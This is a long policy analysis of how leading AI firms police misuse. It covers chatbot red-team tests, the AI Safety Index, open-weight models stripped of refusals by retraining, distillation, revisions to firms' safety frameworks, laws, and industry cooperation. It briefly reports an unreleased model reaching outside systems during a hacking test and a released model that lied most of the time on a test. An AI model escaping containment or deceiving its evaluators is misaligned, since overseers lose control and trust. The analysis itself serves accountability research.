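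The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots and published the results in March 2026. Researchers posed as teenage boys who were planning violent attacks and asked about targets and weapons. Eight of the chatbots usually helped. Perplexity and Meta AI did so almost every time, while Claude refused about two-thirds of the requests and Snapchat's My AI refused just over half. The researchers used no special technique, so the test shows what an unskilled user might get. Several companies said they had improved their products since the tests in late 2025.

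Fraud is harder to test, because refusing everything that could be part of a fraud would make a chatbot useless. In September 2025 Reuters and a Harvard researcher asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to help write deceptive emails to elderly people. They could persuade all six to help. They then sent a selection of the emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11 percent clicked on a link. The same chatbot sometimes refused a request in one conversation and accepted it in another, so a fair comparison would have to repeat each request many times.

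Most of these tests measure only refusals and classifiers, so a firm could do well on all of them while employing hardly any investigators. The results also go out of date quickly, since firms had replaced most of the tested models by the end of 2026.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the broadest public ranking. It grades nine firms on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from published documents, benchmark results and a survey that five of the firms answered. Seven outside specialists then graded each firm in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The grades follow the American university scale, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F.

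The table shows the overall result and the grade for current harms, the area closest to misuse. The last two columns describe each firm's business only roughly and are not part of the index.

| Firm | Overall | Current harms | Main customers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Businesses | None |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | Consumers and businesses | Smaller models |
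| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Consumers and businesses | Smaller models |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | Consumers | Older models |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | Businesses and developers | Main models |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | Businesses | Many models |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | Consumers | Older models |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | Consumers and developers | Main models |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Businesses | Many models |

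The index is only a rough guide to how well firms police misuse. By a generous count, about a third of the indicators concern misuse, such as tests of dangerous capabilities, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and protection against retraining that removes safeguards. Others concern whistleblowers, company structure or plans for controlling AI more capable than people. Even the grade for current harms includes user privacy and military contracts. No indicator specifically measures how many investigators a firm employs or how quickly it stops a fraud.

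Meta ranks fourth overall but below Z.ai and Alibaba on current harms, so the overall grade could mislead a reader who wants to know which firm is most likely to refuse a harmful request.

The index also rewards disclosure, so a firm that polices misuse well but publishes little will get a poor grade. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba didn't answer the survey. The panel chose its own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the specialists disagreed.

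The institute also campaigns on AI. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in October 2025 a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a firm has endorsed the 2025 statement and whether it took part in the institute's survey. Neither concerns stopping fraud or hacking. Two indicators are too few to explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, and DeepSeek's low grades fit the results of the two government and company tests. However, small differences in the ranking deserve little trust.

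### Open-weight models

A firm that publishes a model's weights gives up most means of policing misuse, because it has no accounts to watch and can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but users can retrain it to comply. In 2023 researchers removed most of the refusals from one of Meta's Llama models with less than $200 of computing, without making it noticeably less capable.

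A firm can still act before it publishes a model. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell short of the level it considers high risk. A firm can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) showed that small models trained without certain biology texts stayed ignorant of the subject even after a long attempt to teach it to them. But such a model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it in a request. Shah and colleagues' worry about damaging useful abilities may also apply more strongly to larger models.

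Hosting companies can also do some of the policing. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people rent access from a host, which can check its customers and ban them. But people who want to misuse a model can choose among many hosts, or buy the hardware if they have enough money. For example, China-based developers of targeting software connected the software to a model on their own network while also using Claude.

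DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish the weights of their main models, while Alibaba and Mistral publish many of theirs. OpenAI and Google publish smaller models and keep their best ones closed, and Anthropic publishes none. Competition helps explain this pattern. A firm with the best model can charge a high price for it, but a firm that is behind may gain more by giving its model away and attracting developers who will pay for related services. Weaker competitors therefore have the most reason to release their models in the way that makes misuse hardest to police. They can also have good reasons unrelated to competition, since open weights let hospitals keep data on their own computers and let researchers examine a model closely.

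The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed models on average. Two months later, the AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates combine many abilities into one number, and the gap may be wider for the long, difficult tasks that matter most in hacking. If a similar gap persists, a safeguard on a closed model delays a capable misuser by about half a year, unless the open-weight developer leaves the dangerous ability out of its model.

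Copying could shorten the delay. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of training its Qwen models on Claude's answers, and counted more than 151 million such exchanges between May and July 2026. In Anthropic's own experiments, a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if few of the copied answers concern those subjects, and it doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic is describing a competitor, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. The risk of copying also gives Anthropic a selfish reason to police its accounts, because the same checks that stop misusers protect its product from imitators.

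### Why the firms differ

All nine firms in the index compete in much the same market, yet their scores range from 0.33 to 2.66, so competition alone can't explain the differences. Competition might explain why no firm scored higher than C+, but strict grading by the panel might also explain it, and nobody can observe how the same firms would behave without rivals.

A firm's position in the race fits the results better. The three top-ranked firms also make some of the most capable models. A lead may give a firm more room to spend on safety, as Askell and colleagues suggested. But the leaders also have more money, attract more attention from regulators and have models with more dangerous abilities to guard, any of which could produce the same ranking.

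The ranking gives mixed support to the idea that corporate customers push a firm to be more careful than consumers do. Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses, is at the top, but Mistral also sells mainly to businesses and is at the bottom. OpenAI, which has a very large consumer audience, is second.

National law doesn't fully explain the grades either. American firms received grades from C+ to F under the same federal law. Mistral came last, though it is based in the European Union, which has the strictest general law on AI. This isn't strong evidence that the law fails, because European rules also cover foreign firms that sell there, and the European Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, after the institute had finished collecting evidence. The panel attributed the ratings of the Chinese firms Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely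 to regulation and not to the firms' own initiative, but the three ratings still differ.

Leadership could explain what remains. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, and they hire people who share their concern. But once a firm is rated highly, one can always describe its managers as responsible people. To test this explanation, someone would have to rate the managers before seeing the firms' results.

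Nine firms are too few to separate these explanations. Even if competition, customers, law and leadership each took only two values, there would be 16 combinations, and at least seven would have no firm. The firms also influence one another, so they are not nine independent cases.

Comparisons within one firm avoid some of these problems, because the managers, the law and the customers stay roughly the same. Anthropic guards its stronger models more closely than its weaker ones. Researchers at Z.ai tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up when its safeguards ruined the results. According to Anthropic, they then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American firm's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. A firm's policing can therefore depend on how dangerous it thinks a particular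 model is, which a single grade for the whole firm hides.

To test whether competition matters, researchers would need to track the same firms as competition changes. They could send the same harmful requests every month and see whether a firm refused fewer after a rival launched a better or more permissive model. They would also need to include harmless requests, because a firm that refuses less may only have made its classifier more accurate.

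## What AI firms promised, and how the promises changed

Most leading AI firms have published a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities the firm tests for and which safeguards they trigger. Firms revise them every year or so, and comparing the versions shows how a firm's promises changed as competition continued. The frameworks cover only the most severe harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and Anthropic's first definition was almost the same. Romance scams and nude images of classmates fall under the firms' ordinary rules for users.

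### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Under this policy, if a model could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, Anthropic would release it only after leading experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. The tests had to cover hacking as well as weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic would also run misuse classifiers on the model and ensure that requests and answers were kept for at least 30 days. More generally, it promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safety measures.

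In a footnote to this version, Anthropic wrote that just because other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and it would consult governments before making one.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (14 May 2025) described the misuse safeguards in more detail. Anthropic had to build several layers of defence, show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get consistent help with a catastrophe, and fix new weaknesses quickly. If it fell short, it had to withdraw the model unless temporary measures, such as blocking some answers, gave the same assurance. But a new footnote widened an exception that had once required something like a rogue state, so that an ordinary competitor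 could trigger it. If another developer reached the same level of danger, or was about to, without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", Anthropic wrote. It would then publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (24 February 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its existing protections against people with basic scientific training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, vetting of users who need fewer restrictions, and rewards for people who find weaknesses.

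Anthropic no longer makes a general promise to pause. It now promises to delay a highly capable model, meaning one that could greatly speed up the work of top research teams, in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic must then at least match their precautions. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

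Since April 2026 the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in other cases. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, dated 8 July, says that the company "would strongly consider pausing". Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November.

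### Misuse safeguards and pauses

Anthropic's promises about misuse and about pausing changed in different ways. The 2026 rewrite kept the basic safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and no longer makes them depend on what rivals do, so in that respect the misuse promise is firmer than it was in 2025.

The 2026 text is weaker in other respects. In 2025, Anthropic expected to need stricter safeguards for AI that could help expert teams develop new biological weapons, though it had yet to define them. In 2026, it promised only to extend protections of the existing strength to more kinds of request, and moved the stricter standard to its recommendations for the industry. The new text also has no rule about withdrawing a model whose misuse safeguards fall short.

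Hacking has also dropped out of Anthropic's written policy. The 2023 version required expert tests for it, the 2025 version listed it as a subject for continuing study, and the 2026 versions set no danger threshold for it. Yet Anthropic withholds its Mythos models from the general public, so a firm can act more strictly than its policy requires.

Even before the rewrite, the promise to pause training did little to stop customers from misusing a model. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could continue training once it had protected the model's weights against theft, even if its safeguards against misuse were not ready. Those safeguards affected only whether it could release the model. Dropping the pause therefore weakened the policy's protection against theft more than its protection against misuse by customers.

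Cost may explain why Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers lasted longer than its promise to pause. The classifiers had become far cheaper to run by January 2026, which made that promise cheaper to keep. A pause costs a firm more as its sales grow and as more rivals come close to catching up. This fits the idea that firms keep the promises that cost them least, though a single company's history can't establish it.

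Anthropic has replaced some fixed duties with goals that it sets and grades itself, and one of these has led to real work on misuse. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the goal, which was to develop an internal method of attacking its chemical and biological classifiers that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and announced that it had met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with reward programmes it had run since April.

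### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards as medium or lower. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets two levels of danger. Before releasing a model with "High" ability in hacking, or in biology and chemistry, OpenAI must have misuse safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, it must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the new version, leaving influence campaigns to its ordinary rules.

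OpenAI added a clause about competitors at the same time. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, it can do so only if overall risk does not increase. OpenAI also promised to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

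The Critical level became relevant in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal hacking test. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and began preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

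On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for hacking. This means OpenAI stopped some training at about the time its framework would have called for it. But it acted because of what a model had done in a test, not because of a criminal customer. It is also hard to tell how much the written promise mattered, since OpenAI sets the Critical standard and decides when a model meets it.

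In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause release or development, or take other precautions, if a model reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready. Under the February 2025 version, a model that reaches a misuse threshold cannot go into general release until an internal body approves a written argument that the model is safe. Google DeepMind added that some measures help society only if every relevant developer takes them, and that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar.

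Meta's framework, also from February 2025, covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Meta would not release a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing a critical-risk one. But a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's own might no longer qualify, so the definition could work like a competitor clause even though it didn't mention competitors.

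By July 2026, the AI Safety Index panel had concluded that all four firms had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The firms' misuse safeguards don't follow the same simple pattern.

| Framework | Main misuse safeguard | When release must wait | If a rival lacks safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Expert attack tests and classifiers | Until experts fail to get seriously dangerous help | No change, except in an extreme emergency |
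| Anthropic, May 2025 | Layered defences that withstand persistent attacks | Until the defences or an equivalent are in place | Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Protections at least as strong as before | No specific rule for misuse | Basic safeguards stay, but stricter ones are only recommendations |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe harm | Until OpenAI judges them sufficient | OpenAI may adjust them, under conditions |
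| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A written argument that release is safe | Until an internal body approves it | Adoption may depend on other developers |
| Meta, February 2025 | Measures that reduce the risk to a moderate level | While the risk remains high | A model may no longer count as uniquely dangerous |

### The case for and against competitor clauses

Anthropic attributes its 2026 rewrite to a collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its chance to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Another reason, which Amodei gives in his November essay, is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

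Another reason is that Anthropic's original policy gave staff a motive not to find danger, because such a finding could have forced a ruinous delay. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic gave in to this pressure. His account appears in Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI firms' safety policies.

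Critics reply that such clauses tie every firm's standards to those of the least careful one. Gallagher argues that rules companies write for themselves will converge on the weakest. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among those who criticised OpenAI's changes in 2025. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that firms' scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors who pay for huge training runs won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the rewrite had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

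The firms' argument is much stronger for pauses than for misuse safeguards. A firm falls behind if it stops training, but it can run a cheap classifier and keep improving and selling its model. Anthropic seems to accept this distinction, since it kept its basic misuse safeguards but dropped its general promise to pause.

A firm still has a case for loosening its misuse safeguards when a rival has none, because their drawbacks can outweigh the harm they prevent if most blocked misusers go elsewhere. But the firm that benefits from loosening its safeguards also decides whether the rival's model is as capable and as easy for criminals to use.

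The condition for loosening may also be met often. If open-weight models stay only months behind the best closed ones, some developer will release an equally dangerous model without effective protection soon after most new capabilities appear. A promise with a competitor clause might then bind a firm only while its models are ahead of its competitors' models.

OpenAI's condition that it stay stricter than the rival limits the damage, but it doesn't prevent a gradual decline. Suppose a careless developer spends $5 million a year on safeguards and three others spend $20 million each. If one of the three cuts its spending to $6 million, it is still stricter than the careless developer, and the other two can then do the same. Total spending falls from $65 million to $23 million, although none of the three has broken the condition. OpenAI's separate condition that overall risk must not increase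 could stop this, but each firm might judge that its own cut made little difference.

### Whether the firms kept their word

Gallagher describes several disputed cases, though most concern dangers other than misuse. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with High ability in hacking. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards in case the model acted against the company's wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the rule applied only if the model could also work alone for long periods, an ability the company had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics concluded that the wording was clear.

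Google's case bears more directly on misuse, because under its framework Google uses tests to decide when misuse safeguards are necessary. In February 2026 it released an improved version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google first pointed to the safety tests of Gemini 3 Pro, then added that it had done more. It did not publish a new report until a week later, when it released a new model that seems to have powered the improved Deep Think.

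In the clearest case, xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later, xAI released a model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules and selects which cases to report, so its cases don't show how often firms break their promises. But in each case, the firm interpreted its own rules when a release was at stake.

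Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied promises more systematically. Seven companies made eight commitments to the American government in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Several commitments concern misuse, including having people inside and outside the company attack a model to find its weaknesses, sharing information about attempts to bypass safeguards, protecting model weights from theft, and marking AI-generated images and audio.

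The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company got a point for each question if its publications showed that it had done what was asked. The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The six highest scores, all at least 60 percent, went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies that had signed the commitments earlier tended to do better.

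The companies scored worst on securing model weights, where the average across three questions was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company with good security could still score low because it kept the details from thieves, and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and point out that the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments.

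The scores are therefore better evidence of openness than of policing. On a yes-or-no question, a company with a token programme also gets the same point as one with a large programme. The question closest to ordinary enforcement was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse. No question covered how much fraud or hacking those teams stop. The study also doesn't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. The researchers recommend that future agreements contain more precise promises that suit each company's business and that the public can check.

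### Laws that rely on firms' own frameworks

Some of these promises now have legal force. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the firms' frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law covers misuse, including help with weapons of mass destruction and serious cyberattacks, but doesn't specify what safeguards a firm must have. A firm may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change, so it may also include a competitor clause and lawfully use it.

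The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In early 2026, Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annual revenue, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. That spring, Gallagher found that nobody was making the companies follow their own rules.

A law that makes firms keep their promises gives them a reason to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance document separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner than the policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from the voluntary policy.

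OpenAI (2026) published a separate legal document in May, saying that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. Having two documents can be innocent, since a company may want to try ambitious practices without risking a fine for every failure. But the public then can't rely on the law to enforce the more ambitious document.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach of making firms publish a framework and keep to it. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have set an actual standard by forbidding the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes before signing it that December. The law takes effect in January 2027, so the state has not yet been able to enforce it.

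The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply and names the risks that signatories must examine, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Each firm still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but it must justify them to the European Commission, which can reject them as inadequate. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused. Firms that don't sign must still obey the act. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how strict it will be.

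People disagree about whether laws should set the standard directly. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know what good safeguards are. Gallagher partly agrees, but thinks independent experts should write the rules under a government regulator, as they do for US company accounts. Outside audits alone wouldn't be enough, because an auditor who checks a firm against a weak framework will report that it complied. In his November essay, Amodei calls for legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and audits, along with evaluators working inside the companies.

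### Laws on intimate images

American law on sexual images is more specific. The federal Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, websites that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a rule the Federal Trade Commission enforces. But the act covers only publishing and hosting, so it does not require an AI firm to prevent its model from making such an image if the firm does not host it for others to see.

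State and local authorities have used other laws against the makers of these tools. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular "nudify" websites in 2024, and about ten had closed or blocked Californians by mid-2025. In January 2026, California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop its Grok chatbot from producing such images. A California law that took effect the same month also covers companies that knowingly keep a nudifying service running, for example by hosting it or processing its payments. These companies can be liable if they continue after a warning.

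## Joint action among rival AI firms

The leading AI firms warn one another about attackers and weaknesses, but none can make another tighten its safeguards. In 2026 several of them called for common standards and for legal permission to make more agreements with one another. Critics suspect the firms want protection from cheaper competitors.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work together on the safety of the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined later. SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, isn't a member, and neither is any start-up or smaller company, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The Forum includes the four firms with the highest scores in the AI Safety Index but none of the other five, which include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. Most of the suppliers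 that someone blocked for misuse could turn to are outside the Forum.

In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the agreement covers flaws in models, such as ways to bypass safeguards, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or hacking. It also covers threats, defined as attempts to break into or manipulate a model. A studio that pays for Claude and uses it to run fake dating profiles doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

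By February 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of security flaws and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the agreement to develop advice and test data for biology and hacking requests that could serve good or bad ends. The Forum planned to try sharing with other AI firms next. It does not say how many warnings its members exchanged or how many attacks these stopped, so the value of the exchange is hard to judge.

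This kind of sharing is the easiest cooperation to maintain. A firm that tells a rival about a jailbreak loses almost nothing, and the rival can fix its own model before the same attackers try it there. But the agreement is voluntary, and the Forum describes no inspections or penalties, whereas the nuclear operators' institute could inspect plants and report bad ones to the regulator. A Forum member could take the warnings, contribute few of its own and leave its safeguards weak.

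### Copying of the firms' own models

Distillation is the training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this with Claude. Distillation spreads dangerous abilities and reduces the advantage that the copied firm spent money to gain.

Firms have reason to fight distillation together. Suppose a copier needs 900,000 answers, and each of three firms investigates any customer who collects more than 400,000. The copier can take 300,000 from each firm and go unnoticed, but the firms would easily spot it if they compared records. Also, if only one firm blocks a copier, the copier moves to another American model that may be nearly as good.

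Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months. He didn't say how much of the change came from distillation and how much from the foreign laboratories' own research. Just Security also cites a proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that firms share signs of suspicious accounts, where their traffic comes from, how they behave and coded versions of their requests.

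*Frontier Model Forum*, an online article for business readers, reports that the Forum's three most prominent members began sharing intelligence about Chinese copiers of their models on 6 April 2026. But Meserole testified that members had been very cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Both accounts can be true if the firms exchanged warnings without agreeing on a response.

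### Does cooperation follow the firms' own losses?

The firms' record is more mixed than it would be if they cooperated only to protect themselves. In that case, they should have done most about copying and least about misuse that hurts other people.

| Misuse | Main victims | Joint action |
|---|---|---|
| Copying of models | The firms | Some intelligence sharing from April 2026 |
| Weapons and serious hacking | The public | Sharing of jailbreaks, test data and advice through the Forum from 2025 |
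| Child sexual abuse material | Children | Shared lists of known images, and a 2024 pledge by ten firms to keep such images out of training data and test their models |
| Election deception | Voters and candidates | A 2024 accord among 20 technology companies, and occasional tips between firms |
| Ordinary fraud | The people defrauded | No comparable agreement among AI firms |

The pledge on child abuse attracted a wider range of firms than the Forum has. Thorn, a child protection group, and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit network, organised it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI signed, as did Mistral and Stability AI, which publish model weights. These firms lost little business by joining, as was the case with the shared lists of known images.

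Companies outside the Forum, including TikTok and X, also signed the election accord in Munich in February 2024. The signatories promised to help detect and label deceptive fakes of candidates and false information about how to vote. But the accord covered only that year's elections, didn't require companies to remove the fakes and had no penalties. OpenAI's later tip to Anthropic about the Kenyan political posts led to a ban, a more concrete result than can be traced to most joint pledges.

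The firms were sharing information about weapons a year before their known joint work on copying. This counts against the simplest form of the theory that they act only to prevent their own losses. But it is weak evidence that they care about strangers, because legal worries held back their work on copying, and a biological attack that used one firm's model could damage the reputation of all of them.

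Fraud is a better test of the firms' motives, because a romance scam seldom brings blame on the whole industry. The firms have organised least against fraud, so their own losses seem to explain much of their joint action, provided that those losses include shared blame and the threat of new laws. But this broader theory is hard to disprove, since a firm can fear blame for almost anything. If Congress removed the legal obstacles to joint action, the firms' response would be better evidence. If they rapidly expanded their joint work on copying but changed little in their joint work on weapons, that would suggest that commercial losses matter most.

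### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. A firm may delay a model or ban customers on its own, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with a rival that both will do so. The government can seek large fines, and customers who lose money can sue for three times their loss.

Exchanging technical information is usually the safest form of cooperation. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, said the law shouldn't prevent companies from legitimately sharing information about cyber threats. Congress explicitly protected such sharing in 2015, though ArcaMax reports that political disputes have held up a long-term renewal of that protection. Warning rivals about a new jailbreak is presumably lawful too, because it resembles warning them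 about a computer virus. Exchanging prices, costs or release dates is much riskier, because rivals can use this information to avoid competing.

AI firms can warn each other about a particular customer without agreeing on how to respond. For example, OpenAI can tell Anthropic that an account ran a propaganda campaign, and Anthropic can investigate and decide for itself what to do. If all the firms agreed in advance to refuse anyone whom one of them had banned, a court could treat the agreement as a boycott, and an honest customer banned by mistake might lose access to every leading model.

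An agreement to delay or withhold products is riskier still, because it reduces what customers can buy, as a cartel does. Courts condemn some such agreements automatically and judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Public safety counts for little in that balance. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that such bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. AI firms that claimed competition was making their models dangerous would be making a similar argument.

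A Just Security article argues that legal uncertainty also discourages cooperation that is probably lawful. Researchers who find a flaw may need to warn a rival within hours, but their company's lawyers can't give general permission because the legality of each case depends on its facts. Formal advice from the government often takes months, and in late 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The article's writers support an exemption bill they helped develop, so they have an interest in showing that the problem is serious. They rely partly on what employees said in private meetings, and they acknowledge that rivalry may also discourage firms from cooperating.

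Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes leave firms more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) proposes another route, in which a state authorises the cooperation. Courts generally accept this only when the state clearly adopts the policy and supervises the companies, so firms couldn't simply write a private agreement and ask a state to approve it.

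Joint action carries a legal risk. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown of AI development, which could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit doesn't prove that an agreement existed. But even a firm that wins such a case has to pay lawyers, and a government promise not to prosecute wouldn't prevent customers from suing.

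### The Banks and Schiff bill

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July 2026 by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would create an exemption for two kinds of cooperation. Firms could share information and help one another against certain AI risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of a model to reduce those risks, if they first described the risk and the planned restriction in writing to the Justice Department. They would not have to wait for the department's approval.

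The exemption covers help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, serious threats to essential services, and AI that people can't control. It also covers copying and theft by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by companies under their control, when this seriously threatens national security. It does not cover dating fraud, sexual images or election deception, so firms that wanted to act together against those would still depend on existing law.

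For example, suppose two firms discover that their new models can help design a dangerous virus. They could notify the department and agree to hold both models back until their classifiers are ready. The exemption would not cover an agreement to hold the models back until prices recovered. If someone sued, the firms would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The department could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

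Some of the safeguards are weaker than they look. The ban on fixing prices, dividing markets and boycotting customers explicitly covers information sharing, but not agreements to delay or limit models. A judge could still find that a boycott had an improper purpose, but only if someone sued, and outsiders might not know they had grounds to sue because the department would have to keep the firms' notices secret. Secrecy makes more sense for the details of a dangerous flaw than for the fact that rivals had agreed to hold back a product.

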